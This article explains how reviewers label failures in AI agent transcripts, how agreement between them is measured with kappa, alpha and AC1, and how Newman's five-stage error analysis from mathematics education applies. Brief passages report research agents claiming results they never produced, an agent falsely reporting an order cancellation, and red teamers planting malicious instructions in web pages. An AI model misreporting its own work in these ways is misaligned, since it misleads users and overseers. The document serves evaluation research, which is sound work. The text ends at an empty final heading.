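# Stage-based error taxonomies for classifying failures in AI agent transcripts

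## Agent transcripts, their reviewers and how agreement is measured

A stage-based error taxonomy sorts failures by where they began in an ordered sequence of stages. The Australian educator Anne Newman devised one in the 1970s for pupils' mistakes on mathematics problems, with five stages that run from reading the question to writing down the answer. People who review AI agent transcripts have a similar job. They read a long record of what an agent did, knowing or suspecting that it failed, and have to state where and how. Competent reviewers can give different answers, which makes it hard to count failures of one kind or to decide what to repair first. Ordered stages like Newman's might make their answers more consistent. Testing this requires a clear account of what the reviewers are labelling and a sound measure of their agreement.

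### Agents and their transcripts

An AI agent is a language model working inside software, called a harness, that lets it act. The harness passes instructions to the model, runs the tool calls that the model issues (such as a web search, a database query or a command on a computer) and returns the results. The model uses each result to choose its next action until it gives a final answer or the harness stops it. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and the harness together. It also warns that mistakes can spread and compound over a run, because later actions build on earlier ones.

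An agent transcript is the step-by-step record of one run. It contains the instructions, the model's recorded reasoning, the tool calls and their results, and the final answer. Many papers call it a "trace" or "trajectory". Each numbered entry is a step, usually one action by the agent and its result. The recorded reasoning is text the model produced before acting, and it may omit things that influenced the action.

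A transcript does not always show whether the agent succeeded. Anthropic separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. An agent may close with "Your flight has been booked" while the database holds no reservation. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes research agents that claim results their own code does not produce, or methods that, according to the logs, they never ran. A reviewer who reads only the agent's final report will miss these failures. The standard for success can also be disputed. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the booking policy that served the user better than the expected solution.

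### What reviewers label

Red-team exercises are one of two settings that call for close reading of transcripts. In these exercises, testers try to make a system misbehave before anyone relies on it, for example by hiding a malicious instruction in a web page that the agent will open. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) describes red teaming as effective at exposing rare, serious weaknesses, but expensive and liable to miss broader classes of risk.

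An incident review is done after something has gone wrong in real use, to find the causes and prevent a repeat. Popchanovska and colleagues classified the responses described in 6,893 press reports of AI incidents. Some form of investigation appeared in 30% to 43% of the reports, depending on the database, though press reports show only what became public. An incident reviewer may have a single transcript, perhaps incomplete, and an organisation waiting for an explanation, whereas a red team may have hundreds of transcripts and know exactly what trap it set in each one.

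In either setting the reviewer may have to supply several labels:

- **Outcome:** whether the run succeeded.
- **Responsible step:** the numbered entry to which the reviewer attributes the failure.
- **Stage:** the kind of work that broke down, such as understanding the task or choosing a method, on the assumption that earlier kinds of work must succeed before later ones can.
- **Mechanism:** how the error happened, for example through a misreading or an omitted check.
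- **Severity:** how much harm followed, or could have.

Research teams pick different subsets of these and add their own. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), for instance, gives a failure separate labels for its source, its stage, the agent capability involved and the failure type.

### The cancelled order

In this invented example, a customer asks an agent to cancel whichever of two orders will arrive later. The shop writes dates as day/month, so order A, due 03/04, arrives on 3 April, and order B, due 12/03, arrives on 12 March. The agent should cancel order A.

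| Step | What the transcript records |
|---|---|
| 1 | The customer's instruction: cancel whichever order arrives latest |
| 2 | The agent requests the order list; the shop's system returns A, 03/04, and B, 12/03 |
| 3 | Recorded reasoning: A arrives on March 4 and B on December 3, so B is the later order |
| 4 | The agent cancels B; the system returns a confirmation with the delivery date "12 March" |
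| 5 | The agent tells the customer that it has cancelled the order that arrives latest |

Four reviewers could read these five entries and each name a different error. The first picks step 3, where the agent misread the dates. The second picks step 4, arguing that anyone can misjudge an ambiguous date and that the real fault was cancelling an order without first checking which convention the shop uses. The third thinks the agent should have noticed that "12 March" in the confirmation contradicted its reasoning, when it could still have tried to reinstate the order. This omission has no entry of its own, so the reviewer has to choose between step 4, where the confirmation appeared, and step 5, where the agent overlooked it. The fourth picks the final answer, because the agent told the customer something false.

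All four describe the transcript accurately. They would all label the outcome a failure, but they disagree about which step was responsible and what the mechanism was. Severity depends on facts outside the transcript, such as whether the shop can reinstate order B and whether the parcel contained socks or medicine.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of transcripts on which two raters (people or models that assign labels) give the same answer. Suppose two raters read the same 100 transcripts of failed runs and answer yes or no to whether a misreading contributed to each failure. Both answer yes on 45 transcripts and no on 40. Only the first rater answers yes on another 8, and only the second does on the remaining 7. They agree on 85 of the 100 transcripts, so raw agreement is 85%.

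Some of that agreement would arise without any skill. The first rater answers yes on 53 transcripts and the second on 52. If each gave out answers at those rates without opening a transcript, both would answer yes on 0.53 × 0.52, or 27.6%, of the transcripts and both would answer no on 0.47 × 0.48, or 22.6%. They would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

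Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. The formula divides the raters' agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here κ = (0.85 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501), which is about 0.70. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

Cohen's kappa applies to two raters who both label every item. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It starts from disagreement:

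α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement, and De is the disagreement expected if all the raters' labels were shuffled at random among the transcripts. The values 1 and 0 mean the same as for kappa. Alpha works with any number of raters and can be used when labels are missing, as long as each item it uses has at least two. This helps when transcripts are long and each reviewer covers only some of them. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) tested this in simulations. After half the labels were deleted at random, alpha stayed within 1% of its true value. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure for three or more raters, came out about a quarter too low because it excludes every item that any rater left blank. Reviewers who skip the transcripts they find hardest could distort either measure, because their labels would not be missing at random.

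Alpha and weighted kappa can both take account of order, so that a disagreement between "minor" and "severe" lowers the score more than one between neighbouring grades. Stages are ordered too, so an analyst who studies a staged scheme must decide whether confusing two neighbouring stages is a lesser disagreement than confusing two distant ones. The published figure depends on that decision.

### When one category dominates

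Suppose the same two raters review a second batch of 100 transcripts, nearly all of which contain a misreading. Both answer yes on 82 and no on 3, and they split on 15 as before. Raw agreement is again 85%. But the first rater answers yes 90 times and the second 89 times, so they would agree by chance on 0.90 × 0.89 + 0.10 × 0.11, or 81.2%, of the transcripts. Kappa drops to (0.85 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812), or about 0.20.

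| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer yes | 45 | 82 |
| Both answer no | 40 | 3 |
| Only the first rater answers yes | 8 | 8 |
| Only the second rater answers yes | 7 | 7 |
| Raw agreement (Po) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Agreement expected by chance (Pe) | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.70 | 0.21 |

High raw agreement means less when one category dominates, because raters then agree more often by chance. This is called the dominant-category effect. *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) shows that two raters who label independently agree on 50% of items if each answers yes half the time, on 58% if each answers yes 70% of the time, and on 82% if each answers yes 90% of the time.

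The low kappa in the second batch reflects a real weakness. The two raters gave 21 "no" answers in total, and the other rater also answered "no" in only 6 of those cases, compared with 80 of 95 in the first batch. The raters can recognise the usual case but are poor at picking out the exceptions, which are often what a reviewer is looking for. This problem comes up in practice because many specific kinds of agent failure are rare. For the label "the drift" in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), raw agreement was 93% to 94% but kappa was only about 0.3.

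Some statisticians regard this behaviour as a defect of kappa. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, asked three evaluators to classify 57 clinical trials on items including whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. Raw agreement on that item was 84%, but kappa was 0.04. The team considered this value misleading and recommended AC1, a measure proposed by the statistician Kilem Gwet. Use of AC1 grew after *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-authored, compared the two measures on diagnoses of personality disorder.

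AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that raters are certain about some items and guess at random on the rest, and he treats an even split between yes and no as a sign of guessing. For a yes/no label, the chance term is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of yes answers. In the first batch, π is 0.525, the chance term is 0.499 and AC1 is 0.70, the same as kappa. In the second batch, π is 0.895, the chance term falls to 0.188 and AC1 rises to 0.82. So when most answers are yes, kappa falls and AC1 rises.

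Vach and Gerke object that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), is an odd benchmark because it is the rate at which two independent raters would disagree. In their sharpest example, two raters each answer yes on 90% of the items but never answer no on the same item. Their raw agreement is 80%, the lowest those rates permit, yet AC1 is 0.76, compared with −0.11 for kappa.

The clinical trial data support the objection. One of the three evaluators put no trials in the "community" category, while the other two put 4 and 6 there. The AC1 of 0.88 mainly reflects agreement on the common design, and is little evidence that the evaluators could agree on which trials were community trials. Kappa hardly resolves this either, because its confidence interval ran from −1 to 1.

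Prevalence-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, is another response. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a study of conversations with an AI reflection agent, reports it alongside ordinary kappa for its two rarest labels. For a yes/no label, PABAK is 2Po − 1. It removes the effect of the dominant category by ignoring how the answers split, so it equals 0.70 in both batches above. *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (2026), on agents that repair security flaws, reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 together, which is a sensible compromise. Printing the four counts would be better still, because readers can compute all these measures from them.

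### What counts as one comparison

An agreement figure also depends on whether agreement is measured on whole transcripts, on individual steps, or on each possible label as a separate yes/no decision.

The same annotations can produce very different agreement figures, depending on how agreement is counted. Popchanovska and colleagues report unusually complete numbers for press reports of incidents, and the same point applies to transcripts. Two annotators each assigned up to five labels from a list of 32 to each of 300 records. They chose identical sets of labels for 81 records, or 27%. Of the 1,417 individual label assignments made by either annotator, 931 were made by both, or 66%. Treating each of the 32 labels as a yes/no decision on each record makes 9,600 decisions, and the annotators agreed on about 95% of them, since most labels plainly do not apply to most records. Kappa pooled over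 those decisions was 0.76, and for the worst single label it was 0.17.

Percent agreement can be misleading when raters mark the step responsible for a failure. If two raters each mark a different step in a 200-step transcript, and every step counts as a decision, they agree on 198 of 200 steps, or 99%, even though they disagree about which step was responsible. Kappa over the steps is about zero, which is a fairer summary. When raters are instead asked directly for the responsible step, kappa is unsuitable because it needs categories that mean the same thing in every transcript, and step 4 of one run has nothing in common with step 4 of another. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of failures in systems of cooperating agents, treats kappa as undefined for the identity of the responsible step and calculates it only for the type of step. Agreement on the step itself can still be measured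 as the share of exact matches, perhaps with some allowance for near misses.

Agreement also depends on how detailed the categories are. In *Coherence Collapse* (2026), a second rater labelled 100 failures of coding agents, and kappa was 0.80 with three broad classes but 0.71 and 0.68 at the other two levels of detail. When two schemes have different numbers of categories, that difference affects how their kappas compare.

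### How many transcripts, and how high is high enough

A kappa estimate based on few transcripts is imprecise. For the two batches of 100 above, the standard large-sample formula gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.56 to 0.84 and −0.07 to 0.47. The second interval includes zero, so even 100 transcripts are not enough to rule out that those raters agree no more often than they would by chance. That interval is wider because the raters gave the rare answer on so few transcripts.

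Smaller samples give even wider intervals. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.46 for the severity of 18 defects, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.81. Language models did the second coding. *Repair or Resample?*, with 536 cases and three annotators, reports a kappa of 0.62, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.69. Precision depends on how many items the raters label, as *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* points out, and hardly at all on what share of the collection those items make up. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many items.

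Analysts often calculate such intervals by bootstrapping. A program draws a new sample from the existing cases, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the measure. It does this thousands of times to see how much the result varies. The program should sample whole transcripts rather than individual steps, because steps from the same run share a task, a model and usually a chain of errors. Treating them as independent observations would make the interval too narrow.

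Published agreement figures usually come with a verbal label. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, called kappas up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They described these divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and introduced them to discuss one worked example, in which two neurologists graded the likelihood of multiple sclerosis from patient records. The neurologists chose the same grade for 64 of 149 patients from Winnipeg.

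The second batch's kappa rounds to 0.20, which is graded as slight agreement. If one rater changed one answer, so that the pair agreed on 83 yeses instead of 82, kappa would become 0.22 and the grade would change to fair. More seriously, kappas from different studies are comparable only if the categories are equally common in both, as Stemler (2004) reports in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*. Vach and Gerke add that the grades should not be applied to AC1, which tends to be higher than kappa on the same data.

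How high kappa should be depends on what the labels are for, according to the university statistics notes *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*. A red team checking whether misreadings are more common than omitted checks can tolerate a fair amount of random disagreement over individual transcripts, because much of it averages out over a few hundred. An incident reviewer with only one transcript can't rely on this averaging.

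### Codebooks, calibration and adjudication

Teams try to raise agreement before they measure it, mainly by writing a codebook of definitions, examples and tie-breaking rules for raters to follow. For the cancelled order, a rule such as "where one error leads to another, label the earliest" would lead most of the four reviewers to label step 3, though the second might still say that misjudging an ambiguous date was not an error.

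Much of the work of writing a codebook is deciding how to label cases that fall between categories. For example, Popchanovska and colleagues wrote a rule that when a company shuts a system down after an incident and later restores it, the record gets two labels, one for the restriction and one for the recovery. But they used such rules to construct their categories and did not include them in the annotators' instructions, which may explain some of the disagreement they found.

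Raters then calibrate by labelling practice material, comparing their answers and discussing the differences until they interpret the codebook in the same way. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, three experts went through five rounds of labelling on a sample of 50 transcripts, and the published kappa of 0.85 comes from the last round. Newcomers using the same codebook might agree much less, since they wouldn't have had the four earlier rounds of practice. Initial agreement in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* was only about 0.3 to 0.4, mainly because some cases fell on the boundary between categories and raters interpreted the finer categories differently.

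Experienced markers with a detailed marking scheme can still disagree. In *Human Fallibility*, Haley, Thomas and colleagues (2009) gave five trained university markers the same student answers to 18 computing questions, and discarded the first ten marks on each question as practice. Agreement, measured by AC1, ranged from 0.15 to 0.97 across the questions and averaged 0.59. On one question, the best pair of markers reached 0.89 and the worst pair 0.01. Stemler concludes that reliability is a property of a particular set of raters at a particular time, and that each new study has to demonstrate it again, even with an instrument that has performed well before.

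Adjudication settles the disagreements that remain after independent labelling, either by discussion or through a further rater. The final labels do not show how far the raters differed, so agreement has to be calculated before adjudication, as it is in *Repair or Resample?* and *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*. Independent labelling is just as important. In *Coherence Collapse*, the second rater saw only the agent's actions, their results and the correct repair, not the labels that the study's automatic rule had already assigned.

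### Reliable labels can be wrong

Every measure described so far concerns reliability, which is whether another rater, or the same rater a month later, would assign the same label. None of them measures validity, which is whether the label captures what it is supposed to capture.

Suppose two reviewers who grew up with month/day dates read the transcript of the cancelled order. Both take 12/03 for December 3, skim past the "12 March" in step 4, and conclude that the agent cancelled the right order. They agree completely that the agent succeeded, and they are wrong for the same reason it was. Calibration can correct shared mistakes like this, but it can also produce them. Stemler relays a warning that training raters until they are forced into consensus may make their ratings less independent and threaten the validity of the results.

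Disagreement between raters limits how accurate they can be on average. If a yes/no question has one right answer and two raters disagree on 15 of 100 transcripts, at least 15 of their 200 answers are wrong, so their average accuracy is at most 92.5%. High agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because both raters can give the same wrong answer.

Some labels may not have a single right answer. An engineer who wants to prevent the next wrong cancellation has good reason to mark step 3 as responsible, while a manager who cares most that customers hear the truth has good reason to mark step 5. The four reviewers would agree about as well under a rule to label the last error as under a rule to label the first, so kappa could be equally high under either. Choosing between the rules requires knowing what the label is for.

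## Newman's five stages in mathematics education

Newman classified errors so that teachers could decide what kind of help a pupil needed. A teacher can't tell this from a wrong answer alone, because one pupil may have misread a word and another may have subtracted incorrectly. Newman, a lecturer in reading education, reasoned that anyone solving a written mathematics problem has to read it, understand it, choose a method, carry it out, and write the answer in an acceptable form. She devised an interview to find out which of these steps a pupil had failed.

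The pupil first tries the question again without help. The interviewer then makes five requests, one for each stage. The wording below comes from *Analyzing Children's Errors on Written Mathematical Tasks* (Clements, 1980).

| Stage | Interviewer's request | What the pupil has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | "Please read the question to me" | Recognise the words and symbols |
| Comprehension | "Tell me what the question is asking you to do" | Understand the question and its terms |
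| Transformation | "Tell me how you are going to find the answer" | Choose a suitable mathematical method |
| Process skills | "Show me what to do to get the answer" | Carry out the method correctly |
| Encoding | "Now write down the answer to the question" | Put the answer in an acceptable form |

Under the first-breakdown rule, the interviewer classifies an error by the earliest stage at which the pupil failed. If a pupil can't read an essential word, and the interviewer judges that this stopped him from understanding the question, the interviewer labels the error "reading", whether or not the pupil could have done the arithmetic. The label therefore depends on an opinion about cause as well as on what the pupil did first. Carelessness, lack of motivation and badly worded questions have separate categories outside the sequence.

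Ellerton and Clements note in *Newman Error Analysis* (1996) that Newman used "reading" narrowly, to mean only the ability to sound out words and symbols correctly, whereas most language experts would include comprehension. *Newman's error analysis*, a guide for teachers from the Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER), presents the same five stages and includes both "reading" and "decoding" in the name of the first.

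### A pupil for each stage

Clements illustrates the stages with an imaginary class test, using errors from real case studies. Two of the pupils make reading errors. Jane, looking for a right angle, reads "angle" as "angel" and asks which way the wings should go. Billy reads "minus" as "minutes" in "What does fifty-six minus forty equal?" He finds no instruction in the sentence, so he adds the numbers. Because 96 is more than 60, he gives his answer as "96 hours".

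Charles makes a comprehension error. Sam goes to bed at ten to nine, John goes 15 minutes later, and the question asks when John goes to bed. Charles reads every word correctly and answers "15", because "it says John goes to bed fifteen minutes later".

Clements describes a transformation error by a boy called John, who has to share 24 lollies equally among 12 children. John understands that he must work out each child's share, but he can't find a sensible method. He divides 24 by 12, takes the result to mean "two twelves", multiplies 12 by 12 and answers that each child gets 144 lollies.

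The last two pupils work out the change from $2.00 for a box of flour. The correct answer is 93 cents. Elaine uses a faulty subtraction procedure and gets $1.93, which is a process skills error. Kelvin gets the number right but writes "93" with no unit, which is an encoding error.

### Newman's 3,002 errors

In 1976 Newman gave 917 grade 6 pupils in Melbourne a test of 40 numerical, spatial and logical questions. From each of the 31 classes she chose four of the five lowest scorers for interview, 124 pupils in all. She shared the interviewing with trainee teachers, mathematics graduates whom she had trained for four hours. The interviews lasted two hours on average because each pupil had made about 24 errors.

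Clements later collected two larger data sets with his own 36-question test. Teachers on training courses interviewed 542 pupils in grades 5 to 7, usually whole classes. University students interviewed another 184 grade 7 pupils, half of them low achievers and half average. The table gives the percentage of errors in each category.

| | Newman: grade 6, low achievers | Clements: grade 5 | Clements: grade 6 | Clements: grade 7 | Clements: grade 7, low achievers | Clements: grade 7, average achievers |
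|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 13 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Comprehension | 22 | 14 | 8 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| Transformation | 12 | 27 | 25 | 27 | 28 | 28 |
| Process skills | 26 | 27 | 32 | 26 | 24 | 23 |
| Encoding | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Carelessness or motivation | 25 | 22 | 28 | 35 | 21 | 38 |
| Number of errors | 3,002 | 637 | 2,499 | 2,022 | 1,437 | 544 |

In Newman's sample, 47% of the errors occurred before the pupil reached the calculation. Ellerton and Clements later used results like this to argue that schools spent too much time on arithmetic drills and too little on the language of mathematics.

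Pupils in grades 5 and 7 made about the same number of errors through carelessness or lack of motivation, 2.6 and 2.5 per pupil. These errors rose from 22% of all errors in grade 5 to 35% in grade 7 because the older pupils made fewer errors of other kinds, so the increase doesn't show that older pupils take less care. Within grade 7, average achievers made fewer of these errors than low achievers (2.2 per pupil against 3.3), although the share was nearly twice as high among average achievers.

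Transformation accounted for a low share of errors in Newman's study because, by her count, only 16 of her 40 questions required pupils to choose a method. Many of the others were bare sums. On the 16 questions that did require a choice, a quarter of the errors first occurred at transformation, close to what Clements found.

### Different questions, different profiles

Ellerton and Clements tested the effect of the question more directly in 1996. They gave 145 Year 7 pupils in Malaysia and 61 in Australia matched Malay and English versions of a 24-question test, and trained experienced educators to do the interviews. The overall profiles were fairly similar, with transformation at 46% of errors in Malaysia and 44% in Australia, but the profiles for single questions were not. This table shows four of the single-question profiles, again as percentages of the errors.

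| Question | Country | Pupils who got it wrong | Reading | Comprehension | Transformation | Process skills | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find 940 − 586 | Malaysia | 13% | 11 | 16 | 5 | 16 | 53 |
| | Australia | 33% | 15 | 10 | 0 | 35 | 40 |
| 20 children, 4 more girls than boys: how many boys? | Malaysia | 90% | 0 | 21 | 78 | 0 | 1 |
| | Australia | 59% | 0 | 6 | 86 | 0 | 9 |
| 12 apples, one-third removed: how many remain? | Malaysia | 56% | 1 | 40 | 44 | 0 | 15 |
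| | Australia | 26% | 0 | 56 | 25 | 0 | 19 |
| 15 km takes 3 hours: how long for 20 km? | Malaysia | 46% | 1 | 37 | 46 | 5 | 10 |
| | Australia | 44% | 0 | 4 | 89 | 0 | 7 |

On the bare subtraction, most errors were careless or process errors. On the question about boys and girls, nearly all were comprehension or transformation errors, and nobody in either country made a process error. Some of these rows are based on few cases. Only about 19 Malaysian pupils got 940 − 586 wrong, so a single pupil changes a share by about five percentage points. The difference between the first two questions is far too large to be explained by such small numbers.

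Ellerton and Clements suggest labelling questions by the errors they tend to produce, so the one about boys and girls would be a "Transformation" question. An error profile therefore depends on both the solvers and the questions. The same is presumably true of agents, so if two agents attempt different tasks, their profiles may differ because of the tasks.

### Is the order a hierarchy?

In *Implications of Newman Research for the Issue of What Is Basic* (1992), Ellerton and Clements explain that Newman called the sequence a hierarchy because failure at any stage prevents the solver from reaching a satisfactory solution, except by luck. This is plausible as a claim about what a correct answer requires, but a pupil who fails at one stage can still continue to later ones. The boy with the lollies chose a senseless method, then multiplied 12 by 12 correctly and stated his answer without difficulty.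 Billy misread the question and still reached "96 hours".

Newman's data can't test the order of the stages, because her interviewers didn't check whether a pupil who failed at one stage could have managed the later ones. Another Melbourne researcher, D. P. Casey, did look beyond the first failure. In 1977 he had 30 trainee teachers interview 120 of his own grade 7 pupils about 15 multi-step problems. A typical problem gave the price of three tyres as $100.02 and asked for the price of five. When a pupil made an error, the interviewer recorded it and helped the pupil past it so that the attempt could continue.

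Casey found three or more errors behind 38% of the wrong answers. A label that records only the first breakdown would have left out at least two errors for each of those answers. Unlike Newman's method, Casey's also shows whether a pupil can do the later work once someone has corrected the earlier failure.

Clements points out that 45% of Casey's errors arose at or before the choice of method, close to Newman's 47%. But reading and comprehension errors made up 35 percentage points of Newman's total and only 4 of Casey's, while errors in choosing a method made up 12 points of Newman's and 41 of Casey's. White (2009), in *A Revaluation of Newman's Error Analysis*, considers the two sets of results hard to compare because Casey could count several errors on one question. The pupils and the problems also differed.

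Casey also observed that solvers go back to earlier stages, for instance when they reread the question halfway through a long calculation. Ellerton and Clements reply that the hierarchy still gives the order of the essential steps, even if a solver revisits some of them. But if a pupil divides $100.02 by three incorrectly, then looks at the question again and misreads "five" as "four", the rater must choose between the division error, which happened first, and the reading error, which belongs to an earlier stage. Newman claimed the hierarchy only for one-step problems, where this conflict seldom arises.

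Two later studies offer statistical evidence on the hierarchy, but it is not strong. *Difficulties in solving context-based PISA mathematics tasks* (Wijaya, van den Heuvel-Panhuizen and colleagues, 2014) analysed the written answers of 362 Indonesian pupils to questions from PISA, the international school survey. Weaker pupils made more transformation errors, and stronger pupils made more errors in carrying out procedures. The team argues that this confirms Newman's argument, because weaker pupils may never have reached the calculation. But the same pattern would appear if coders rarely looked for a second error after finding a wrong method. Coders could assign several codes to an answer, yet they recorded only 1,718 errors in 1,532 wrong answers.

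Juárez Ruiz, Solano and Hernández Pacheco (2020), in *Análisis de errores de Newman en la resolucion de problemas de lógica*, ask whether an early error should invalidate all later work, even if that work is coherent. They coded each of Newman's five error types separately, as present or absent, in 123 written answers by 49 Mexican engineering students. They correlated the types using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1.

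Juárez Ruiz and colleagues found that reading and comprehension errors tended to occur together, with a tau of 0.53, and they take this as support for Newman. But if errors at one stage led to errors at the next, the other neighbouring stages should also be closely correlated. Transformation and process errors were unrelated, with a tau of 0.01, while reading and encoding errors, at opposite ends of the sequence, had a tau of 0.44. They suggest that reading and encoding both depend on fluency with language, and a shared ability of that kind could produce correlations without any hierarchy. Their definitions also differ from Newman's, since they count any incorrect use of a concept as a comprehension error.

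Clements himself found a result that a simple sequence of stages can't explain. He included two matching questions in a 20-question test. One was the bare calculation 1 − ¼. In the other, Bill takes one part of a cake divided into four equal parts, and pupils had to give the fraction left. Of 126 grade 6 pupils, 45% got the calculation right and 78% got the cake problem right. At another school he swapped the positions of the two questions, and the figures for 105 pupils were 52% and 91%.

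The cake problem requires more reading, comprehension and transformation than the sum 1 − ¼, so it could not have been easier if pupils had solved it by turning it into that sum. Clements interviewed six pupils who had solved only the cake problem. Picturing the cake helped, and some pupils felt unable to proceed with fractions in numerals, so they had evidently found another way to the answer. Clements concludes that the hierarchy does not imply that word problems are harder than the corresponding sums. His result also means that the stages are not independent, because how a pupil understands a question affects which skills the pupil needs to answer it.

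### What the interview adds

Clements thought that researchers who worked only from written answers were doing little more than guessing. In one of his examples, a pupil had to give the time 115 minutes before 1.00 p.m. and wrote "11.55". The pupil may have converted 115 minutes to an hour and 55 minutes, taken off the hour to reach 12.00, and then attached the 55 to the hour before. Clements says that many other explanations could fit the same answer.

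Clements had himself misjudged the cause of a pupil's error. Another pupil called John, aged 14, had put the fractions 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5 in the wrong order. Before the interview, Clements thought John believed that a larger denominator always meant a smaller fraction. In the interview, John gave a different order and said he was no good at fractions. When Clements asked how he had got his original answer, John said he didn't know and had guessed.

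In 1979, the German mathematics educator Hendrik Radatz doubted that the causes of errors could be definitively classified and arranged in a hierarchy. He argued that the causes interact closely and that the same error can arise from different ways of solving a problem. Clements replied that Newman's and Casey's hierarchies had nevertheless provided a kind of data that earlier research had not.

This reply addresses only part of the objection. Interviews can often distinguish pupils who reach the same wrong answer by different routes, which answers one of Radatz's reasons, but they do not separate causes that act together. A classification can also produce useful data even if its boundaries are uncertain. Clements seems to have seen some merit in Radatz's alternative, which has five categories based on how people process information. He suggests it as a basis for research into why the cake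 problem was easier than the sum.

An interview can also reveal that a pupil answered correctly without adequate understanding. White describes a 1997 study in which Ellerton and Clements discussed every response, right or wrong, with the pupils. They assigned one of Newman's error categories even to a correct answer if the pupil's understanding was inadequate. A method that examines only wrong answers would miss these cases.

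Interviews have their own limits. Newman's took almost 250 hours for 124 pupils. They took place up to two weeks after the test, so the interviewer saw a new attempt, not the original one. Pupils repeated just over 70% of their original errors. For the rest, the interviewer had to infer the cause of the original error from an attempt that went differently.

Unlike a Newman interview, a transcript preserves the original attempt, often with recorded reasoning, but the reviewer can't interrupt the agent partway through to ask what it thinks the task is. If the reviewer questions the model afterwards, its reply is new text and, like a pupil's second attempt, may not reflect what happened in the original.

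### Where one stage ends and the next begins

The interview with the older John shows most fully how Clements chose a label. John read the fractions as "one-third", "one-fourth" and "two-five". He correctly explained that he had to work out the smallest and the largest. When asked how, he said he hadn't "the foggiest". When Clements pointed to 2/5 and asked what it meant, John didn't know.

John's error could reasonably be classified as reading, because he misread a symbol; as comprehension, because he didn't know what the symbol meant; or as transformation, because he could state the task but had no method. Clements chose comprehension because he thought the main problem was the meaning of 2/5, and that the misreading had not prevented John from understanding what the question asked. But if John understood what the question asked, another rater might fairly say that he had passed the comprehension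 stage too.

Ellerton and Clements discuss a similar case involving an 11-year-old Malaysian girl. In her problem, she ate a quarter of a pizza and her brother ate two-thirds, and she had to find how much they ate altogether. She answered "All". In the interview she explained that she had to find the total and that the operation was addition. She drew a quarter of a pizza, then marked two more parts and called each a third. Ellerton and Clements classify this as a transformation error, because she understood the question but did not develop an appropriate strategy.

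That label is open to doubt. She had chosen the right operation, and drawing the fractions is a reasonable way to add them. Her drawing failed because the parts she called thirds were not thirds. A rater could call that an error in carrying out the method or, as with John, a failure to understand a fraction. Ellerton and Clements present the interview as evidence that Newman's procedure allows pupils to use their own methods, in reply to the educator Stieg Mellin-Olsen, who feared it might not. The interview does show this, but a pupil's own method also makes it harder to distinguish errors in choosing a method from errors in carrying it out.

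The codebook itself has the same problem with "wrong operation". Newman defined transformation as selecting the mathematical processes that a problem requires, so a pupil who adds instead of multiplying seems to have failed at that stage. Yet her list of sub-categories, which Watson reproduces in *Investigating Errors of Beginning Mathematicians* (1980), places "wrong operation" under process skills. The definition and the list are consistent if "wrong operation" covers only pupils who choose one operation and then perform another, but the list doesn't include that restriction.

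Wijaya and colleagues classify "wrong mathematical operation/concept" under transformation instead, which has a large effect on their results because this category accounts for 489 of their 723 transformation errors. As published, transformation makes up 42% of all errors and mathematical processing 17%. If all 489 moved to processing, transformation would fall to 14% and processing would rise to 45%. This is the largest shift possible, since some of the 489 involve wrong concepts and would probably stay in transformation. Moving even half of them would make processing errors more common than transformation errors.

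The boundary between comprehension and transformation may be just as movable. In 1992 Ellerton and Clements compared four Asian studies that used Newman's method. Comprehension ranged from 24% to 60% of errors and transformation from 8% to 40%, but their sum stayed between 59% and 71%. Results for the 1996 question about apples follow the same pattern. Comprehension and transformation together made up 84% of errors in Malaysia and 81% in Australia, but transformation errors were slightly more common than comprehension errors in Malaysia, while comprehension errors were twice as common as transformation errors in Australia. The published data can't show whether the pupils differed in this way, the interviewers in the two countries drew the line in different places, or both.

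Even an undisputed stage label gives little information about what caused the error. Clements cites an analysis of 2,826 pupils' answers to 940 − 586, which found 199 different wrong answers. The most common was 446, which a pupil gets by taking the smaller digit from the larger in every column. Many of the others must have come from different mistakes, but a rater could classify a large share of them as process skills errors. Clements recommended the technique for "gross diagnostic purposes". When he spoke to John again the next day, he found that John could shade one-eighth of a rectangle but not three-eighths, a far more specific difficulty than "comprehension" conveys.

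### How far raters agree

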